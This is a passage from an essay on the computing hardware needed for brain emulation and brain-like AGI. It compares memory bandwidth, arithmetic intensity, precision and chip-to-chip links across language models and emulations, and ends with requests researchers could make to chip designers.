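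Neuroscientists also need a model that includes the brain's parts, because they study those parts. To learn what happens when a certain group of cells stops firing, they need a model that contains those cells. They can start with animal brains, which are much cheaper to emulate. At the same cost per neuron as the human emulation, a mouse's 70 million neurons would need about 16 chips and cost under $800 a day, so a laboratory could run the experiment hundreds of times with different settings.

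The third case is preserving a particular person. The accurate game emulator was built for precision partly because old consoles are breaking down, and once the last one fails, only an emulator will show how the games played. Someone who wants to survive as an emulation has a similar reason to insist on detail, since a cheaper system that does the same job would not preserve them. This is also the most demanding use, because drugs, hormones and small genetic differences all change how people learn and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might begin as the right person and, over months, come to behave like someone on long-term medication.

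## What AI researchers should ask hardware designers for

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that choices about which chips to make help determine which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. What researchers ask chip designers for now therefore affects which ideas about intelligence, including brain emulation, will be practical to try later.

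Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying matrices, and the special AI machines of the period mostly ran logic programs. Deep networks became successful only after researchers started using GPUs, which were made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs. Large collections of labelled pictures appeared at about the same time, so hardware wasn't the only cause.

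It is harder to identify ideas that lost out because of the available hardware. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. That may have held back a good idea or a mediocre one, and Hooker admits that nobody can rerun history with different chips to find out.

More recent cases support part of the argument. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried a format that stores the logarithm of each number. In tests it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But DeepSeek's GPUs calculate logarithms slowly, and converting the numbers could add an overhead of 50 to 100 per cent to sending them between chips, so the company dropped the format.

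DeepSeek also shaped its model to fit its chips. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Hooker had complained in 2020 that typical networks activate everything for every example. AI has since become sparser in a way that suits existing chips, because each expert is an ordinary dense matrix, which a GPU handles well. The brain also activates only some of its connections at a time, but those connections are scattered.

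Designers also adapt chips to methods that already have paying users, but not to ideas that have none yet. Zhao and colleagues wanted hardware that applies a separate scale to each small block of numbers, and they note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips now do this. Hooker expected this kind of change, because a designer can safely support one that makes today's networks cheaper.

### Why operations per second mislead

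Chip makers advertise FLOP/s, but a chip can calculate only as fast as it receives data. Gholami, Yao and colleagues found in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) that over 20 years the peak FLOP/s of server chips grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and links 30 times. The gap is still growing, though more slowly in some recent chips. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

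Whether memory bandwidth limits a program's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s and move 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so a program needs an intensity of about 330 operations per byte to use the chip's full computing speed.

Take the multiplication of two matrices with n rows and n columns. It needs 2n³ operations. If each number takes up two bytes, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 6n² bytes. At best, then,

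2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 FLOP per byte

For n = 6,000 the intensity is 2,000, and the H100 can work at full speed.

Now take one synapse in the event-driven emulation. When a spike arrives, the chip does about 100 operations. The synapse fills only 16 bytes, but this kind of memory delivers at least 32 at a time, so reading the synapse and writing it back moves 64 bytes:

100 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6 FLOP per byte

At that intensity the H100 does about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.5% of its peak. Doubling its memory bandwidth would double that speed, but ten times as many arithmetic units would not increase it.

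### Training and running language models

Training suits GPUs because the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens, but it needs a lot of memory. For each parameter, a common training method stores the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages, which together take about 16 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, not counting the memory used to process text.

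A finished model reads a user's prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time, fetching its parameters again for each token. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts the intensity of a DeepSeek-style model at about 1,000 when it reads and about 11 when it writes, even with 64 requests sharing each fetch. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic needs an intensity of roughly 600 to reach its peak speed, so it could run at only about 2 per cent of that peak while the model writes.

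For this reason, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, ask for more memory, more bandwidth and faster messages between chips, but not more arithmetic. Both work at Google, which designs its own AI chips. The only trend they found that needs more arithmetic is diffusion, which produces a whole image or text at once and then refines it.

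Model designers can also reduce the traffic. Much of it comes from the cache, a record of the conversation so far that the model reads for each new token. At a context of 64,000 tokens on the same 64 GPUs, *RoofLang* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 moves 1.24 gigabytes per token and DeepSeek V4 Pro moves 0.08. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs a tenth of the cache memory of DeepSeek's V3.2, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Researchers should therefore check how much of the traffic their model needs before they ask for more bandwidth.

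Links set another limit. Zhao and colleagues imagine each chip holding one expert and handling 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, this takes

32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ÷ (5 × 10^10 bytes per second) ≈ 121 microseconds

DeepSeek alternates between two batches so one can calculate while the other communicates, and each layer takes 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, a user gets at most 67 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Links of 900 gigabytes a second would raise that limit to about 1,200 tokens a second. Each exchange would then take under 7 microseconds, so a fixed delay of even a few microseconds per message would be a large part of the total. Ma and Patterson therefore care more about latency than bandwidth when messages are small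 and frequent.

In simulations from *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), communication took up about 96 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's running time. The total running time ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 seconds across 192 arrangements, so a buyer can run the model much faster with a better network and the same chips.

More link bandwidth isn't always useful, though. DeepSeek calculated that for V4 Pro, each gigabyte per second is enough to hide the communication behind 6.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s of arithmetic, and it asked designers to aim for that balance. At that ratio, 50 gigabytes per second is enough for one H100 running at about a third of its 16-bit peak, and 900 gigabytes per second is enough for more than five H100s at full peak.

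### A system that keeps learning

Language models are cheap to run mainly because many requests share the same parameters. A brain-like system that learns from each day's work would lose this advantage. In *RoofLang*'s calculation, DeepSeek V4 Flash can serve up to 65,536 requests together, so each request's share of the parameter traffic is only 2.3 megabytes per token. If each copy learned from its own user, it would have to fetch its own 13 billion active parameters for every token. At 4 bits each, that is 6.5 gigabytes, about 2,700 times as much. Engineers could avoid most of this extra traffic by sharing the bulk of the model and storing what each copy learns in a small add-on, if the add-on can hold enough.

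Continuous learning also needs more precise numbers. In a common 8-bit format, the next value above 1 is 1.125. If a learning step should strengthen a connection from 1 to 1.001, the chip rounds the result back to 1, so the connection stays at 1 even after a thousand such steps. Storing more bits solves this but increases the traffic. Alternatively, the chip can round at random, with a 0.8% chance of going up to 1.125 and otherwise staying at 1, which gives the right value on average.

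The industry is instead optimizing for finished models, whose connections no longer change. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), DeepSeek prepared V4 for 4-bit numbers during training. Ma and Patterson also recommend high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory found in USB sticks. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for the fast memory on AI chips, and would read just as quickly. But flash wears out with rewriting. If a cell survives 10,000 rewrites, storing a connection that changes once a second would ruin it in under three hours. Flash would therefore make finished models much cheaper but do little for models that keep learning, which could put the latter at a further disadvantage in the hardware lottery.

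### Byrnes's gaming PC

How much hardware a brain-like AGI needs depends on what it has to store. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes makes a very low estimate, betting that a single gaming PC would be enough. He assumes that at most 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allows one FLOP for each, for a total of at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He considers this generous because an engineer could run the brain's algorithm without imitating its neurons. The PC's Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

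Byrnes's first figure for an adult's memory, 10 gigabytes, is roughly what someone would store by taking in 100 bits a second for 25 years. The card reads 10^12 bytes a second, so it could read all of that memory 100 times a second. He doubts that it would need to, since people seem to use only a little of what they know at any moment, which is why a friend sometimes has to jog their memory. Byrnes kept his estimate after raising the memory figure to 100 gigabytes, although the card could read that much only ten times a second. The card also has just 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so the rest would have to go in the PC's slower main memory or on four more cards.

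The most serious objection, from a commenter on the essay, is about arithmetic intensity. The card reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only on dense matrices, but the brain's connections are scattered. A dense version would mostly multiply by zero and would need about 10^17 FLOP/s. A sparse version would skip the zeros but need about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, the bandwidth of 100 such cards. Another commenter argues that every synapse needs its own storage, even when many hold the same information, because they all work at once. At one byte each, they would need 68 terabytes, which would fill 850 H100s.

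Byrnes replies that a program needn't have one number for each synapse, and he is right that an engineer needn't copy the brain's layout. But he also thinks that spare capacity helps the brain learn, and he has to assume that an AGI would use that capacity in less than 1 per cent of synaptic events. Nobody can check that assumption before knowing the algorithm.

Byrnes and his first critic agree on about 10^14 useful arithmetic operations a second, but their bandwidth estimates differ by a factor of 100. The second critic's memory estimate differs from Byrnes's by a factor of almost 700. A request for FLOP/s alone would not address either disagreement. Nor would the forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where 108 people gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for human-level AGI five years after its first demonstration.

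### A detailed emulation

An emulation needs far more memory than a language model (several petabytes without compression) and constantly rewrites that memory. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis that found memory bandwidth and link latency were the main limits for every kind of neuron model it covered, from point neurons to multi-compartment ones. They also note that most GPU software for brain models still lacks basic support for event-driven simulation. Emulation researchers could therefore make a good deal of progress through better software, without waiting for new chips.

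A brain emulation and a language model place similar demands on the network. The emulation exchanges spikes every 100 microseconds. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with two exchanges in each, so at 100 tokens a second it has about 80 microseconds for each exchange.

The neuron equations need 32-bit numbers. Suppose a neuron's voltage is −65 millivolts and should change by 0.001 millivolts in one time step. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers near −65 are about 0.06 apart, so rounding would erase the change every time.

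The table compares the workloads, assuming a trillion-parameter language model and the more complex of the two emulation designs. The range for the brain-like learner reflects the dispute over Byrnes's estimate.

| | Training a language model | Running a language model | Brain-like learner | Detailed emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes, plus a cache for each user | 0.1 to 68 terabytes per copy | 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes |
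| FLOP per byte moved | Often over 1,000 | About 11 when writing | 1 to 4, if copies can't share parameters | About 1.6 for synapses |
| Time between exchanges | Long, and easy to hide | About 80 microseconds | Unknown | 100 microseconds |
| Precision | 8 to 16 bits, with finer running totals | 4 to 8 bits | Probably 16 bits or more, or random rounding | Mostly 32 bits |
| Sparsity | Whole experts | Whole experts | Probably scattered | Scattered |
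| Need for programmability | Moderate | Lowest | Very high | High |

The last row depends on how settled each algorithm is. A company that runs a finished model knows exactly which calculations it will repeat. Nobody knows the learning rule of a brain-like AGI, and researchers building brain emulations are still trying out different models of neurons and synapses.

### A chip for AGI

James (2020), in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, complains that AI chips only speed up software written for one task at a time, and proposes designing the chip first, with general intelligence as its purpose. The chip could rewire the connections between its artificial neurons, and the strengths of those connections would include some randomness, which James thinks helps brains take in new information and be creative. Signals would travel forwards and backwards between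 layers, and different parts of the chip would learn by different rules.

James divides the processor into specialised cores. Some encode and combine the signals from cameras, microphones and other sensors. Others handle movement, logic, mathematics, memory and rules. A decision core chooses an action, and a timing core keeps events in order. The aim is a machine that could, for example, control a football-playing robot without relying on a data centre.

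It is hard to see how a designer could build this. James writes that people still don't fully understand how the brain learns, and doesn't say which learning rules the chip should contain. Without those rules, nobody can work out how many bytes the learning core must move or how precise its numbers must be. Someone would also have to supply the rules for the "rules core". GPUs can already run networks with feedback, random connections and several learning rules, so researchers can test in software whether the combination produces anything intelligent. If it does, they will know what to put in the chip.

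The rewiring is the best part of the proposal because a chip that can change its connections is useful for testing ideas even if James's other guesses are wrong.

### Specialised or flexible

Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, over two or three years, and the most advanced chips probably cost more now. Suppose a special chip costs $50 million to develop and halves the cost of a job. It pays for itself once the owner would otherwise have spent $100 million on that job, which a large AI company can afford but a university group can't. Renting the 20,000 chips for one pruned emulation would cost about $350 million a year, so a special chip that halved that cost would pay for itself in under four months. The obstacle to building an emulation chip is that nobody yet knows which model of the neuron to put in it, not a lack of money.

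A chip can also become obsolete while it is on sale, and Hooker notes that designers want a use that will last more than three years. The companies Groq and Cerebras filled their chips with fast on-chip memory. Groq's memory delivers about 80 terabytes a second, over 25 times as much as an H100's, but holds only hundreds of megabytes. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew such memory and that both companies had to add ordinary memory.

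They have a similar complaint about processing-in-memory, which puts small processors on the memory chips. It offers five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but software has to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. In their experience this is too hard for language models in data centres. They prefer to put the processor on a separate chip close to the memory, which allows pieces about a thousand times larger and still gives two to five times the bandwidth.

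An emulation might suit the smaller pieces better. At 16 bytes per synapse, 64 megabytes holds four million synapses, enough for about 2,000 neurons, and neurons exchange only short messages. Neuromorphic chips already divide work in much this way, so a design that fails for language models might still work for brain emulation.

Flexible chips are slower at any one job than specialized chips, but they remain useful when the job changes. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a new model with 4-bit parameters on older AMD accelerators, which had to unpack the parameters before using them. Unpacking and other overheads slowed the model, but four accelerators still generated more than 1,300 tokens a second for 64 users.

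AI may make specialised chips cheaper to design. In *Beacon* (2026), a team of AI agents searched for designs that balanced speed, energy and cost, and improved the combined score by 25 to 79 per cent over the best older search method. But manufacturing a chip would still take time, and a better search can't determine which learning rule to build in.

### What to ask for

Researchers should ask for larger, cheaper memories that software can rewrite freely, which would benefit all the routes to AGI. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the fast memory on AI chips became 35 per cent more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory became much cheaper until a surge in demand raised all memory prices in 2026. Researchers should also ask for bandwidth that stays high when the data is in small, scattered pieces. Language models need this less than emulations do, but it would let people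 test sparse networks fairly.

Faster handling of small messages is another safe request. DeepSeek wants a separate processor for network traffic, because communication can occupy up to 20 of the H800's computing units during training. It also wants one network to connect chips within and between machines. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on priorities for the next decade, expects link delays and coordination to become the main sources of overhead as models spread over more chips, and warns that faults such as undetected data errors could make systems up to 100 times less reliable. Better error detection matters most for a system that keeps learning, because it may build on a corrupted memory for months, whereas operators can reload a frozen model.

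Researchers should send designers test programs along with these requests. One could generate text for a single user, another could update billions of random 16-byte records, and a third could exchange small messages between a thousand chips every 100 microseconds. Buyers would learn much more from how long each program takes than from peak FLOP/s, and designers could run the same tests on a simulated chip before making it.

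The value of other requests depends on how AGI is built. More 4-bit matrix circuits and high-bandwidth flash would be useful if AGI comes from large models that mostly stay fixed after training. Built-in learning rules and random rounding would be useful if it comes from a brain-like learner, though random rounding would cost little to add and could also help ordinary training. Circuits that solve ion-channel equations are useful only for detailed emulation, and only if the field settles on those equations.

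AI companies will pay for the first group without encouragement. Hooker argues that neuromorphic, analogue and other hardware without an immediate market needs steady public and private funding, and some new materials take 10 to 20 years to develop. That money would be best spent on reprogrammable chips. They are slower and harder to use, but a research group could test many learning rules on them before anyone spends $50 million building one into silicon.
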